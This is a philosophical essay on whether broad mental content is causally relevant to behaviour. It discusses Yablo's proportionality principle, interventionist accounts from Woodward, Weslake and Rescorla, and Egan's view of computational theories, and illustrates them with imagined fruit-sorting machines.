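The extra requirement rules out the scarf. The absence of a cough from anyone in a borrowed scarf does not ensure the absence of annoyance, because someone wearing their own scarf may still cough. The requirement also seems to rule out H's meaning. A machine in L has no state that means "bruised", and its gate stays shut. But a machine in H that has spent its life among plums also has no state with that meaning, and its gate opens.

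A defender of broad content could reply that people in the peach orchard are not considering plum sorters. The realistic alternative to a state that means "bruised" is L, and between these two states a difference in meaning does go with a difference in what the gate does. This reply has some force, since even H fails the requirement if we count every possibility, including one where the machine is in L with a stone wedged in its gate. Some possibilities have to be left out, and Pettit's definitions provide no rule for choosing them. But a defender who leaves out every machine with a different past also leaves out the twins, and so assumes what the argument from twins disputes.

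## Yablo: causes must fit their effects

When a cough annoys a conductor, the cougher's borrowed scarf is irrelevant to the effect. A complete description of someone's brain contains much more irrelevant detail, and in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* Yablo argues that mental states are often better candidates for causes than brain states because they leave it out. But broad content also looks like irrelevant detail, since a twin without it would make the same movements. Yablo spends much of the paper arguing that the comparison with the twin does not rule out broad content as a cause.

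### Screening off and proportionality

Yablo's best-known example is a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red objects. The pigeon sees a crimson disc and pecks. The disc's being crimson was sufficient for the peck, but the pigeon would also have pecked at a scarlet disc, so the disc's being red seems to fit the effect better.

To make this precise, Yablo uses an unusual notion of a part. Suppose that Socrates guzzled his hemlock. The drinking is then part of the guzzling, because guzzling is drinking with a further condition added. In general, A is part of B in this sense if B is A restricted to some of the possible situations in which A could occur. Being red is therefore part of being crimson. The two main definitions are:

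- *Screening off*: one candidate cause x screens off another candidate y from an effect e if and only if, had x occurred without y, e would still have occurred.
- *Proportionality*: c causes e only if (i) none of c's parts screens it off from e, and (ii) c screens off from e whatever it is part of.

Being red passes both (i) and (ii). Being crimson fails (i), because the pigeon would still have pecked if the disc had been red without being crimson. Being coloured fails (ii), because the pigeon would not have pecked if the disc had been coloured without being red.

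Similarly, a particular brain state may be one of many ways of being in pain, in which case being in pain is part of being in that brain state. If someone would still have winced had different neurons realised the pain, the pain screens off the brain state and is the better candidate for the cause. The brain state also doesn't make the pain redundant, just as a patch's being red and round can be sufficient for a pigeon to peck at it without making the patch's redness irrelevant.

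List and Menzies give a real example from Richard Andersen and colleagues, who recorded neurons firing in monkeys' brains and used average firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, with 67.5% accuracy. Many sequences of firing in individual neurons produce the same average. If the monkey had formed the same intention through a slightly different sequence, it would presumably have reached for the same target.

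### Thick and thin attitudes

Yablo calls the exclusion problem the threat "from below" and the problem about twins the threat "from within". Proportionality answers the threat from below but seems to make the threat from within worse. Oscar wants water and reaches for a glass. His twin, who wants XYZ, would have reached for one too. The internal state they share seems to screen off Oscar's desire for water, just as the disc's being red screens off its being crimson.

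Some philosophers would reply that only Oscar reaches for water. Yablo agrees that the twins do different things under some descriptions, but he does not want to rely on this, because both also simply reach out. He wants to show that the argument fails even for this shared movement, which is a more ambitious aim than Burge's or Baker's.

His answer begins with the wording of the principle, whose condition (i) disqualifies a candidate only if one of its own *parts* screens it off. So it matters whether the internal state that Oscar shares with his twin is part of Oscar's desire.

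That depends on how much the desire includes. Suppose Oscar's desire for water includes thinking of it as the clear liquid that comes out of taps. Without its connection to H2O, this desire would still include an internal state that could move his hand. Yablo calls such a state a surrogate, and calls an attitude *thick* if it has a surrogate as a part. The surrogate may well screen off a thick desire.

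A *thin* attitude includes much less about what goes on inside. Oscar and a chemist who thinks of water only by its formula could both want water, in some way or other. Each could have this desire without being in the other's internal state, so neither internal state is part of it. Oscar's internal state may still screen off the thin desire, but under proportionality this doesn't count against the desire.

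To disqualify thin attitudes, a critic needs a stronger principle, which Yablo calls *superproportionality*: c causes e only if c screens off every other candidate cause from e and no other candidate screens off c from e. The principle covers all rival candidates, not only parts and wholes.

Yablo thinks an argument of Bertrand Russell's shows that superproportionality is too strong a requirement. A cause that precedes its effect works through an intermediate event. Given the intermediate event, it makes no difference whether the earlier one occurred, and without the intermediate event, the earlier one would not have been enough. So superproportionality would imply that nothing causes a later event. The relevance test in the argument from twins had the same flaw.

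### How often every candidate would fail

Yablo also estimates how often superproportionality would leave an effect without a cause. Suppose n candidate causes all occur together. One candidate survives a comparison with another only if it screens off the other and the other does not screen it off. If each condition is as likely as not to hold, the chance of surviving is 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4.

Each candidate has n − 1 rivals. If the comparisons are independent, its chance of surviving them all is (1/4)^(n−1), and its chance of failing at least one is 1 − (1/4)^(n−1). The chance that all n candidates fail is then:

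(1 − (1/4)^(n−1))^n

This is (3/4)², or 56%, for two candidates, (15/16)³, or 82%, for three, and (63/64)⁴, or 94%, for four. Ordinary proportionality eliminates candidates much less often, because only parts and wholes can eliminate each other. Yablo notes that the candidates can all fail in this way only if there are at least four of them, and that this would be rare even then.

The calculation assumes that one candidate's failure is independent of another's, which Yablo admits is not quite true. At most one candidate can survive, because a survivor has to screen off all the others. Correcting for this makes little difference. If the individual screening-off facts are independent, the chance that some candidate survives is n × (1/4)^(n−1), so the chance that all fail is 50% for two candidates, 81% for three and 94% for four.

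Uneven odds would only make it likelier that every candidate fails, as Yablo says. If the chance that any candidate screens off any other is p, the chance of surviving a comparison is p(1 − p), which is highest, at 1/4, when the odds are even.

But real candidate causes, unlike coin tosses, can be unevenly matched. When a fire melts wax, the heat screens off the smoke, but not vice versa. Someone who thinks that broad content has no causal role believes that the internal state screens it off in the same way. A calculation that assumes the two are evenly matched cannot refute that belief.

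A critic could also use a weaker principle, on which a candidate fails only if a simultaneous rival screens it off and it does not screen off that rival. This would exclude the smoke but not earlier causes. Two candidates could never eliminate each other, and three would all fail only if each eliminated the next in a circle, which has about a 3% chance on Yablo's odds.

The weaker principle would disqualify Oscar's thin desire for water only if the desire did not screen off his internal state. So the critic would have to show that Oscar would not have reached for the glass if he had wanted water without being in that particular internal state. But he would probably have wanted water in some other way and still reached for the glass.

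### Paris and the cat

Broad content may have an advantage here. Yablo says that he gets anxious whenever he believes he is in Paris. He could form that belief by reading a sign at an airport, without thinking about wine, baguettes or unfiltered cigarettes. This is a problem for a defender of narrow content, who might suggest that the cause is really a belief that he is in a place with those things. There are so many ways to think of oneself as being in Paris that no manageable description in purely internal terms would cover them. They belong together because each is a way of believing that one is in Paris, which is outside the head.

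Yablo adapts this argument from W. V. Quine, who discussed a cat that wants to get onto a particular roof. Many physiological states would count as the cat's wanting this, and Quine thought even someone who knew all about cats couldn't pick them out with a manageable anatomical description. We can easily group them, though, by describing what the cat wants.

The locality premise creates a difficulty for this defence. Anyone who believes that they are in Paris must be in one of the internal states that go with that belief, so being in one or another of those states is part of the belief, however many there are. If a twin in a perfect replica of Paris is in one of them, the twin is anxious too, although the twin's belief is about a different city. Being in one or another of the states therefore seems to screen off the belief, even if no single state is part of it.

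Yablo therefore has to deny that being in one of the states on such a list is a candidate cause, and he has an independent reason to do so. A pigeon that pecks at red objects might also peck if someone gave it food, tickled its chin or stimulated its brain. If every such list were a candidate cause, "a red target, or food, or a tickle, or brain stimulation" would replace the red target as the cause of the peck.

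According to *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, Yablo later proposed balancing proportionality against naturalness, meaning how far a property marks a real division in the world. A broad belief and an internal state might then both be "local maxima". Each would include some irrelevant detail, but removing that detail would make the cause less natural.

The Paris case is still less convincing than the cat, because the states that produce the anxiety may share a fairly natural internal property. Suppose the anxious visitor wakes up in an unfamiliar hotel and believes only that this is the city where a grandmother was born. If the grandmother was born in Paris, this belief is in some sense about being in Paris, but it need not cause any anxiety. The beliefs that do cause it probably all revive the same memories and associations, which a twin could share.

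So the example shows that thoughts of baguettes are too narrow a basis for the explanation, but not that every internal explanation would be too narrow or too gerrymandered. Quine's argument has a similar limit, since states with nothing anatomical in common might still play the same role in the cat's psychology.

### Which alternatives are nearest

List and Menzies offer a simpler way to say that a cause should contain the right amount of detail. The presence of F makes a difference to the presence of G if and only if:

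1. if F were present, G would be present; and
2. if F were absent, G would be absent.

They judge each conditional by the situations where its "if" clause is true that are most like the actual one. They allow several situations to tie as most similar, even when F is actually present. Otherwise the first condition would automatically be true whenever F and G both occurred, so it could not exclude causes that are too general.

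Their example is a drug that cures patients only in doses of 150 mg or more. A patient takes 150 mg and recovers. Taking at least 150 mg made the difference, because any such dose would have worked and any smaller dose would not. Taking more than 50 mg did not make the difference, because 100 mg would not have worked. Nor did taking exactly 150 mg, because 200 mg would also have worked.

Oscar's belief that there is water in the glass can also meet both. Without this belief, he would most likely have thought that the glass was empty, and he would not have reached for it. He would have had his twin's belief instead only if he had grown up on a different planet, which is a much more distant possibility. On this account, the twin case does not show that Oscar's belief made no difference.

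But this conclusion depends on which situations count as nearest. List and Menzies accept that similarity varies with context. They also assume that, if the pigeon's target had not been crimson, it might have been another shade of red.

Jäger (2021), in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, describes a case where that assumption fails. Scientists put one crimson disc and one blue disc in a box, pull out the crimson one and show it to the pigeon. If the disc had not been crimson, it would have been blue and the pigeon would not have pecked. So the disc's being crimson now makes a difference to whether the pigeon pecks, even though the pigeon responds to red as before.

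The same thing can happen with content. Suppose a farm owns both the peach sorter and the plum sorter, and workers toss a coin each morning to decide which to use on the peaches. Today they use the peach sorter, and a badly bruised peach opens its gate. If the machine in use had not been in a state that meant "bruised", that would most likely have been because the coin had landed the other way. The plum sorter would then have been in H, meaning "mouldy", and its gate would have opened too. So H's meaning makes no difference on this farm, but it may on a farm that owns only one sorter. It is hard to believe that the causal role of a machine's content depends on which other machines the farm owns.

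Jäger also objects that nothing settles how many situations count as nearest. If only a few do, an intention to wave at someone or other might make a difference to waving for a taxi. If more do, only the intention to wave for a taxi makes a difference. If still more do, neither intention does, because in some of those situations a friend distracts the person.

Jäger therefore returns to a principle closer to Yablo's that excludes badly disjunctive events. A cause must be *required*, meaning that if any less specific event, apart from the excluded ones, had occurred without it, the effect would not have occurred. It must also be *enough*, meaning that no more specific event is required. Even the target's being red is not enough by this standard, since the pigeon also has to be able to move. The full cause is a long conjunction that includes everything the effect required.

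These repairs do not solve a problem that *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* attributes to Verónica Gómez Sánchez. A coin makes a certain sound when it hits the floor. If its value had been different, its size or shape would probably have been different too, and so would the sound. So the sound depends on the coin's value in the way that Oscar's reaching depends on his belief about water. The coin's size and shape screen off its value, but they are not part of its value, because a coin of the same size and shape could have been worth something else. Yablo's principle therefore does not disqualify the value, though it seems obvious that the value has no effect on the sound.

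This is a serious objection to using the principle to defend broad content. When Oscar thinks that the glass is empty, both the content of his belief and his brain are different. Someone who wants to know whether content matters will ask what happens when the content varies while his brain stays the same, and interventionists disagree about whether that is a fair test.

### Is proportionality a condition on causes?

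Other critics doubt the principle even in the pigeon example. Shapiro and Sober (2012), in *Against proportionality*, reject the view that a causal statement must cite only what the effect needed. In one of their examples, a variable Y is 6 when another variable X is 3 and also when X is 22. It would be odd to deny that X's being 3 caused Y to be 6 just because X's being 22 would also have made Y 6.

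McDonnell (2017), in *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality*, argues that most ordinary causal claims would be false if causes had to fit their effects. For example, Socrates died because he drank hemlock, but another poison would also have killed him. A dog's bark woke the baby, but a slammed door would have too.

The principle also has trouble with backup causes. Suppose Suzy breaks a window with a rock, and Billy would have broken it if she had not thrown. "A child's throw" fits the effect better than "Suzy's throw", so the principle implies that Suzy's throw was not a cause of the breakage. But McDonnell notes that almost everyone who writes about causation agrees that it was. *Proportionality in Causation, Part I* points out that Yablo did not treat proportionality as strictly necessary, but thought that the more proportional of two candidates was normally preferable.

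In *Relativizing proportionality to a domain of events*, Touborg (2022) tries to keep the proportionality requirement by making it relative to a range of candidate causes. When someone says that drinking hemlock killed Socrates, listeners leave "drinking poison" out of the range, and the claim is true relative to the candidates that remain. If both are in the range, only drinking poison counts as the cause. Touborg thinks this explains why people accept that a weight of 1,600 kg made a platform collapse until someone suggests that any weight over 1,000 kg would have done so.

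The proposal could make both sides right about the twins. When people discuss why Oscar reached for the glass, nobody is considering the state of wanting either water or XYZ. Once a philosopher mentions Twin Earth, that state enters the range under consideration and screens off Oscar's desire for water. This explains why broad explanations seem fine in everyday conversation but doubtful in philosophical discussion. But a critic who thinks that content has no effect even in everyday cases would want a reason for leaving the wider state out.

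Woodward (2021), in *Proportionality*, agrees with Shapiro and Sober that disproportionate claims can be true, and treats proportionality as a virtue that claims can have to a greater or lesser degree. It is true that the target's being scarlet caused the peck, but this claim omits that other shades of red would have had the same effect. The claim that the pigeon would peck at any coloured target is false.

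This version seems the most sensible. It implies that citing Oscar's desire for water leaves out that a desire for XYZ would also have moved his hand, while citing his exact brain state leaves out that many other brain states would have moved it too. Neither omission makes a claim false, and which is worse depends on what someone wants to know.

McDonnell also prefers to treat proportionality as a virtue of explanations, but points out that if it does not determine what causes what, it cannot answer the exclusion argument, which is about causes. It cannot answer the argument from twins either. If content has no causal relevance, an explanation that cites it does not become a causal explanation by having the right amount of detail.

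### What ordinary explanations cite

Yablo's defence covers only thin attitudes, so its value depends on whether people cite thin attitudes when they explain what someone did. They seem to, since a sentence like "Oscar thinks there is water in the glass" doesn't specify how he thinks of water and could be true even if he spoke no English.

But such sentences explain behaviour partly because listeners supply what they leave out. If we describe Oedipus's desire without saying how he thought of Jocasta, it is also a desire to marry his mother, and nobody could understand the courtship from that description. Paul's two beliefs about arthritis illustrate the same problem. If Oscar had thought of the water only as the solvent in an experiment, he might have been very thirsty and still not drunk it.

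The explanation of Oscar's reaching therefore relies on his thinking of what is in the glass as something to drink. A twin can think of XYZ that way too, and this way of thinking is neither a long list nor unnatural. Once listeners include it in the attitude, the attitude is thick and contains an internal part that screens the whole attitude off from the movement.

Thin attitudes are more useful when people can come to the same action in very different ways. Suppose three passengers hurry to the station because they believe the train leaves at nine. One read it, another heard it from a friend, and the third worked it out from last week's journey. Citing their belief explains their action well because it leaves out how each of them formed it. Even here, they probably share an internal state, such as a disposition to hurry if the clock shows ten to nine, and their twins would share it too.

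## Testing content's causal relevance by intervention

If Oscar had thought that the glass was empty, his belief and his brain would both have been different, so it is hard to tell which of them mattered. Scientists often face this problem when two factors go together, and they deal with it by changing one while controlling the other. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward built a general theory of causation, called interventionism, on this practice.

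### What an intervention is

An *intervention* changes one variable from outside, so that any change in another variable must come through the first. Michael Rescorla, who applies Woodward's theory to psychology, gives two examples in the 3:16 interview *Bayesian Models*. Heating the gas in a container raises its pressure, so temperature is causally relevant to pressure. Moving a lamp changes the length of a flagpole's shadow but not the pole's height, so the shadow's length is not causally relevant to the height.

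An intervention need not be anybody's action. Earlier theories of this kind relied on the idea of a free action, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes as an inadequate basis. Weslake (2024), in *Exclusion Excluded*, sets out the conditions that Woodward uses instead. Roughly, something is an intervention on X with respect to Y if:

1. It causes a change in X.
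2. It is enough, at least in some circumstances, to settle the value of X.
3. It affects Y only through X.
4. It is not correlated with any cause of Y that works by a route that bypasses X.

Conditions 3 and 4 exclude confounded experiments. If a gardener always gives fertiliser dissolved in water, and the plants grow taller, the water may have caused the growth.

Woodward defines causes relative to a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations for how they depend on one another. A model of the sorters might contain two equations:

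- state = H if reading > threshold, and L otherwise
- gate = open if state = H, and shut otherwise

X is causally relevant to Y in a model if some possible intervention on X would change Y while every variable off the path from X to Y stays fixed at some value. The relevance test used in the argument from twins wrongly made the reading irrelevant to the gate. Woodward's definition avoids this flaw because H lies on the path from the reading to the gate, so it doesn't have to stay fixed. The tuning is relevant for the same reason, since it affects the gate through the threshold.

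### Two ways to change what H means

One way to test whether what H means affects the peach sorter's gate is to change the machine's history while keeping its local state the same. Suppose workers tune it on plums instead, and an engineer makes sure that the threshold still comes out at 0.6. If tuning determines content, H now means "mouldy", but a reading of 0.7 still opens the gate.

The other way is to retune the machine for a different job. The workers in the peach orchard decide to reject overripe peaches instead of bruised ones, and they find that a threshold of 0.8 works best. H now means "overripe", and a reading of 0.7 no longer opens the gate. The output has changed only because the threshold has. If the old threshold of 0.6 had also worked best for overripe peaches, H would have changed its meaning and the gate would have moved exactly as before.

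Under Woodward's conditions, only changing the history seems to be a proper intervention on content. Retuning affects the gate through the threshold, which bypasses content, just as the gardener's method affects the plants through the water. So content seems irrelevant to the gate. But someone who thinks content is causally relevant can object that the same reasoning would exclude many causes that nobody doubts.

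### When the background cannot stay fixed

Hitchcock, in *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, describes a picture hook that supports up to 20 pounds. Someone hangs a 32-pound picture on it, and the picture falls. The fact that it weighed more than 20 pounds was surely relevant to the fall. Yet nobody could change whether the picture weighs more than 20 pounds while keeping its weight at 32, because weighing 32 pounds necessitates weighing more than 20.

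Michael Baumgartner used this kind of dependence to argue against interventionists who believe in mental causes. Suppose someone winces in pain, and the pain depends wholly on the firing of certain neurons. Anything that stops the pain must also change the neurons, which have their own causal route to the wincing. An intervention on the pain would have to affect the wincing only through the pain, so no such intervention is possible. On the interventionist account, it follows that the pain does not cause the wincing.

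Woodward rejects the demand behind this argument. In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011), he argues that exclusion arguments rest on a mistake about what to hold fixed. In *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* (2022), he adds that an intervention on a higher-level variable changes its lower-level base at the same time, and that the base is not a confounder.

Weslake states the exemption more exactly by requiring the variables in a model to be independent, so that every combination of their values is possible. Conditions 3 and 4 then apply only to routes that appear in some model with X and Y. A picture's exact weight and whether it weighs over 20 pounds cannot appear in the same model, so neither can confound the other.

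There are good reasons for this exemption besides the support it gives to mental causation. A psychologist who tests whether anxiety affects exam results doesn't try to hold every neuron fixed. And for almost any variable, we can define another that necessitates it, so without the exemption almost nothing would count as a cause.

Weslake also mentions an argument by Elliott Sober about probabilities. To test whether C makes E more likely in background conditions X, we compare P(E | C & X) with P(E | not-C & X). If X necessitates C, the probability of not-C & X is zero, and the second quantity is undefined. The comparison then can't be made, so it gives no evidence that C is irrelevant to E.

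The exemption remains controversial. In *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024) develop what they consider the strongest version of the interventionist exclusion argument so far, but they also propose a way around it.

### A base that includes the past

The exemption covers H because a voltage of 4.1 necessitates H, so nobody could take the machine out of H without changing the voltage. But the local state does not necessitate that H means "bruised", since the plum sorter has the same local state and H means something else there. The content can therefore change while the local state is held fixed, so the reason for the exemption does not apply to the content.

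This matters to functionalists and externalists about content because, as Weslake points out, both are committed to mental properties that depend on more than the physical state that produces the behaviour. They are also the philosophers who most often want mental properties to be distinct from physical ones and still have effects.

Weslake nevertheless finds a way for interventionists to count broad content as a cause. The sorters can illustrate it:

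| Tuned on | Local state | What the state means | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaches | H | Bruised | Open |
| Peaches | L | Not bruised | Shut |
| Plums | H | Mouldy | Open |
| Plums | L | Not mouldy | Shut |

Suppose a model has variables for content, local state and the gate. If we hold the machine in H, changing "bruised" to "mouldy" leaves the gate open. Now suppose the model has a variable for the machine's history instead of its local state. If we hold that history fixed in the peach orchard, we can change "bruised" to "not bruised" only by putting the machine into L, which shuts the gate.

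Weslake uses a definition on which X is a cause of Y if it is a cause of Y in at least one correct model. Content meets this definition because it is a cause of the gate's opening in the model with the history, even though it is not a cause in the model with the local state.

This seems too easy, and Weslake agrees. The same reasoning applies to a pocket calculator, a difficulty Weslake credits to Rescorla. Suppose someone enters 7 + 5 and the display shows 12. The user could decide that the numerals count dozens, and the display would not change. But if the interpretation stays the same, pressing 8 instead of 7 changes both what the calculator represents and what it displays. So there is a model in which the meanings of the calculator's states cause its output, though hardly anyone believes that they do. Weslake concludes that interventionists need to explain what is wrong with this model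 and why the corresponding model of a mind doesn't have the same flaw.

Weslake argues against simply rejecting every model of this kind, because some give the right answer. For example, a match would still light if everything in the air except the oxygen were removed, but not if the oxygen were removed. Weslake still counts the presence of air as a cause of the match's lighting.

That example supports content's causal relevance less than it seems to. Because the air around them contains oxygen, people can safely say that the match needed air, but "it needed oxygen" is a better answer to the same question. If content is a cause only in the way that air is, the local state corresponds to the oxygen and gives the better explanation.

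### Rescorla's solution

Figdor called it a universally acknowledged truth that broad content can do nothing in a classical computational mind. Rescorla disagrees in *The Causal Relevance of Content to Computation* (2012). He starts with a strengthened version of the worry Block raised in 1990 and answers it within an interventionist theory.

In the interview, Rescorla traces the worry to Fodor's picture of the mind as manipulating symbols according to their form alone. He thinks that anyone who accepts this picture has nearly accepted that content is irrelevant, so he rejects the picture.

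He argues that Turing's theory never required it. The definition of a Turing machine mentions symbols but doesn't specify that they are purely formal items to which somebody later attaches a meaning. This is a fair point about the definition, but it doesn't affect the locality premise, which is about what the next state depends on, not what makes a symbol the symbol it is.

Rescorla's positive argument relies on a distinction between derived and original content. A calculator's states have derived content, which people can change without affecting the computation, so he agrees that it is causally irrelevant. A person's thoughts have original content, which depends partly on how the thoughts function in the person's mind and on the person's dealings with the world. To make Rescorla want orange juice instead of water, someone would have to replace one mental representation with another, and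 he would then behave differently. At least some interventions on original content therefore change behaviour, and he thinks this is enough for causal relevance.

The case shows that it matters whether a person wants water or orange juice, but these desires differ inside the head as well as in what they are about. Pressing 8 instead of 7 on the calculator is also an intervention of this sort, so the existence of *some* intervention that changes the output can't distinguish people from calculators.

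Nobody can reinterpret a person's thoughts at will, which is supposed to distinguish them, but a different history could still have given the same brain different contents. The sorters are an intermediate case. If tuning determines what H means, the growers cannot change its meaning just by deciding to. Yet a different tuning history that left the threshold at 0.6 would have had no more effect on the gate than such a decision. Whether a content has effects seems to be a separate question from how difficult it is to change or who is responsible for it.

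Rescorla also holds that many mental representations are "semantically permeated", meaning that their content is part of what makes them the representations they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Computational Theory of Mind* describes Fodor's contrasting early view that a single type of mental symbol, WATER, could denote either H2O or XYZ. If Rescorla is right, Oscar and his twin have different types of representation, and nobody could change the content of Oscar's representation while keeping the representation itself.

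Classifying representations by what they are about may be good scientific practice, but it doesn't by itself bring content under the exemption, because an opponent can describe the local state in other terms and hold that fixed instead. The twins' neurons still fire in the same pattern, and the two sorters are still at 4.1 volts.

### The slow-speed prior

Rescorla's 2018 account of psychological explanation relies more on actual science. He argues that psychologists explain people's perceptions and actions by specifying how these would have differed if certain mental states had been different. His main examples come from Bayesian models of perception, in which the visual system estimates what is out there by combining sensory signals with prior probabilities.

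One common hypothesis is that the visual system gives a high prior probability to objects' moving slowly. For a hypothesis *s* about speed and a sensory signal *e*, Bayes' rule gives:

P(*s* | *e*) = P(*e* | *s*) × P(*s*) / P(*e*)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an object is either slow or fast, and that a blurry signal has a probability of 0.3 if the object is slow and 0.6 if it is fast. With a prior of 0.8 for slow, the probability that the object is slow given the signal is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.12), or about 67%. If an intervention reduces the prior to 0.5, the same signal gives 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.30), or about 33%. The system now treats "fast" as more probable.

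Rescorla reports that manipulating the slow-speed prior makes objects appear to move faster, and that the prior gives a unified explanation of several motion illusions. The explanation doesn't describe any neural mechanism, but he thinks that doesn't make it worse, just as an economist can explain inflation without describing the gears in the presses that print banknotes.

Siegel and Craver (2023) defend mechanistic explanation against Rescorla and Woodward. They argue that these critics conflate different problems about laws and models that only describe a phenomenon, and that mechanistic and interventionist theories should not be treated as rivals.

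Even if Rescorla is right about mechanisms, the perceptual experiments don't test the difference between twins. They compare the same person before and after a prior changes, and the person's brain has presumably changed too. Nobody has compared two matching brains whose priors are about different things. The experiments support the claim that psychologists can explain perception by citing representational states, but not the claim that broad content contributes anything beyond the local state.

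### Giving the vehicle the credit

This suggests a general objection to interventionist defences of content. Whenever an intervention on content changes behaviour, it also changes the vehicle, so the change in the vehicle could be the only cause of the change in behaviour. For example, different neurons fire when a desire for orange juice replaces the desire for water, and the threshold moves when workers retune the sorter.

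The usual reply is that causes at different levels need not exclude each other. In a comment on Hitchcock's essay, Woodward gives the example of a dilute gas. Its pressure depends, to a very good approximation, only on quantities such as temperature and volume, so someone who knows these learns nothing more about the pressure from the molecules' exact positions and speeds. It would be strange to conclude that the temperature has no effect on the pressure because the molecules push on the walls.

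Content resembles temperature in this respect, as the orchard with three makes of sorter showed. But the comparison is limited in the same way as the one with the square peg, because the content of a sorter's state can change while the local state stays the same, whereas the temperature of a gas cannot change if every molecule keeps its position and speed. We can therefore vary content while holding the local state fixed, which is impossible with temperature, and the change in content makes no difference. This result justifies crediting the vehicle rather than the content, without relying on a general prejudice in favour of lower levels.

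Harbecke and Shagrir (2026) give another reply in *From Computational Indeterminacy to the Causal Relevance of Mental Content*. They accept that computation is insensitive to content but deny that content is therefore causally irrelevant. Their argument relies on the fact that one physical state can realise several formal computations. For example, a circuit that gives a high voltage only when both its inputs are high computes "and" if high voltages stand for 1, but "or" if they stand for 0.

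An appeal to content might settle which of these computations the circuit performs, and so which one belongs in an explanation of what it does. But the output voltage would be the same whichever computation it performs. The proposal would help with the argument from twins only if some effect depended on which computation the circuit performs and not just on its voltages.

### What the choice of variables affects

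Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, observes that high-level features can satisfy Woodward's condition for being causes just as well as fine-grained physical ones. An artificial example shows how easily a feature can satisfy this condition. Suppose a sorter is "odd" if its voltage, in tenths of a volt, is an odd number. At 4.1 volts the peach sorter is odd. Changing the voltage to either 4.2 or 2.8 would make the sorter even, but 4.2 would leave the gate open and 2.8 would shut it. So some intervention on oddness changes the output, though oddness clearly doesn't open the gate.

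One way to exclude oddness is to require that an intervention have the same effect however it comes about, which Woodward calls realisation independence. H meets this requirement in a working sorter, because any change that takes the machine from H to L shuts the gate. Broad content doesn't meet it, because the peach sorter's state could stop meaning "bruised" in two ways that affect the gate differently. The gate would shut if the machine entered L, but would stay open if the machine had a different past.

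Weslake doubts the requirement because the presence of air doesn't meet it either. It seems better to keep the requirement and say that the match needed oxygen, since without the requirement it is hard to see what would exclude oddness.

Hitchcock suggests a more practical guide, which is to choose variables that are useful in many models. A picture's exact weight, for example, helps predict whether it will fall off a particular hook, how much it will cost to ship, and whether one person can lift it. Content may do well by this standard, since the same description applies to machines with very different parts. This is a reason to include content in a model, but it doesn't change what would happen if the content varied while the local state stayed the same.

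Causal claims are true because of what would happen under the interventions that causal models represent, and not, as Weslake emphasises, because of the models themselves. Whichever variables we choose, a different history would not move the gate if the reading and the local state stayed the same, and a change from H to L would shut it. The choice of variables affects only whether, given these facts, content counts as a cause.

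Broad content can reasonably be said to pass an intervention test for causal relevance if the alternatives are limited to those with the same history and surroundings, which excludes growing up on Twin Earth. But narrow content would pass this test equally well, because people with the same history and surroundings can differ in broad content only if they also differ internally.

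## Whether the formal computation already explains everything

Egan does not have to choose between broad and narrow content. She thinks the contents psychologists attribute to internal states are usually broad, and that this is not a problem because a computational theory can explain what a system does without relying on those contents. In her view, describing what the states represent helps people see how the theory answers the question they began with.

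### Marr's filter

Egan's main example is an early stage in Marr's theory of vision, which filters the image on the retina. Egan (1992), in *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content*, points out that Marr specified this stage with a formula:

∇²G ∗ I(x, y)

I(x, y) is the light intensity at each point of the image. G is a Gaussian, a bell-shaped set of weights that replaces each intensity with an average of those around it, giving nearer points more weight. The Laplacian, ∇², measures how fast the slope of the smoothed intensity is changing. The ∗ means that the filter repeats the calculation across the image.

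Suppose the smoothed intensities along a row of six points are 10, 10, 20, 40, 50 and 50. The steps between neighbouring points are 0, 10, 20, 10 and 0, and the changes from one step to the next are 10, 10, −10 and −10. The sign flips between the third and fourth points, where the intensity rises fastest. Marr called such a flip a zero-crossing, and later stages of his theory use zero-crossings to find the edges of objects.

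The numbers in this calculation don't have to be about light and could just as well be temperatures along a metal rod. Egan borrows an example from Martin Davies, who imagined a component of a visual system, the "visex", and a physically identical component of some creature's auditory system, the "audex". If a surgeon exchanged them, both creatures would function as before. Egan concludes that the visex and the audex are the same computational mechanism, although one normally helps with seeing and the other with hearing.

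*In Defence of Narrow Mindedness* (Egan 1999) defends this way of classifying mechanisms by arguing that it makes a theory more general. The less a classification depends on the surroundings, the more cases its generalisations cover. In a later example, the brain works out how to move a hand to a target by subtracting one position from another. A sailor who knows where the ship and some buried treasure are relative to the home port could plot a course by the same subtraction.

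The formula alone doesn't explain why the filter helps anyone see. The filter helps because sharp changes in brightness that show up at several scales of smoothing usually mark physical boundaries in our surroundings. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan counts such facts about our surroundings as part of the "theory proper", along with the mathematics, the algorithms and the internal structures. She places the statement that a structure *represents* an edge in an "intentional gloss".

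Egan allows one kind of content into the theory proper. When we describe a mechanism as computing a function, we treat its inputs and outputs as standing for numbers or other mathematical objects. Egan calls this mathematical content. She calls contents such as edges and joint angles cognitive content, and treats only these as part of the gloss.

### What the gloss adds

Egan illustrates the gloss with a story about Visua, a mechanism that works out depth from the differences between the two eyes' images. On Earth its states correlate with the edges of objects. On Twin Earth light behaves differently, so the states of an identical mechanism correlate with shadows, and tracking shadows helps creatures there to see. A publisher wants a single textbook for both planets, so the author writes that the mechanism represents "edgedows", which include both edges and shadows. Sales on Earth fall sharply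 because readers need an appendix to find out how edgedows help them see the edges of tables.

"Edgedow" describes the mechanism as accurately as "edge" does, but is less useful to readers on Earth. Its content is still broad, because an identical mechanism on a third planet might track neither edges nor shadows. The example shows that theorists can choose between contents for their readers' convenience, but not that the underlying correlations are a matter of convenience. Egan includes those correlations in the theory proper.

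The fruit sorters fit this account well. A theory of the peach sorter would state its threshold and how often bruised and sound peaches each give readings above it. A grower can use this to work out how many bruised peaches will reach the crates. Adding that H means "bruised" changes none of the figures, but it lets the grower call the rejection of a sound peach a mistake.

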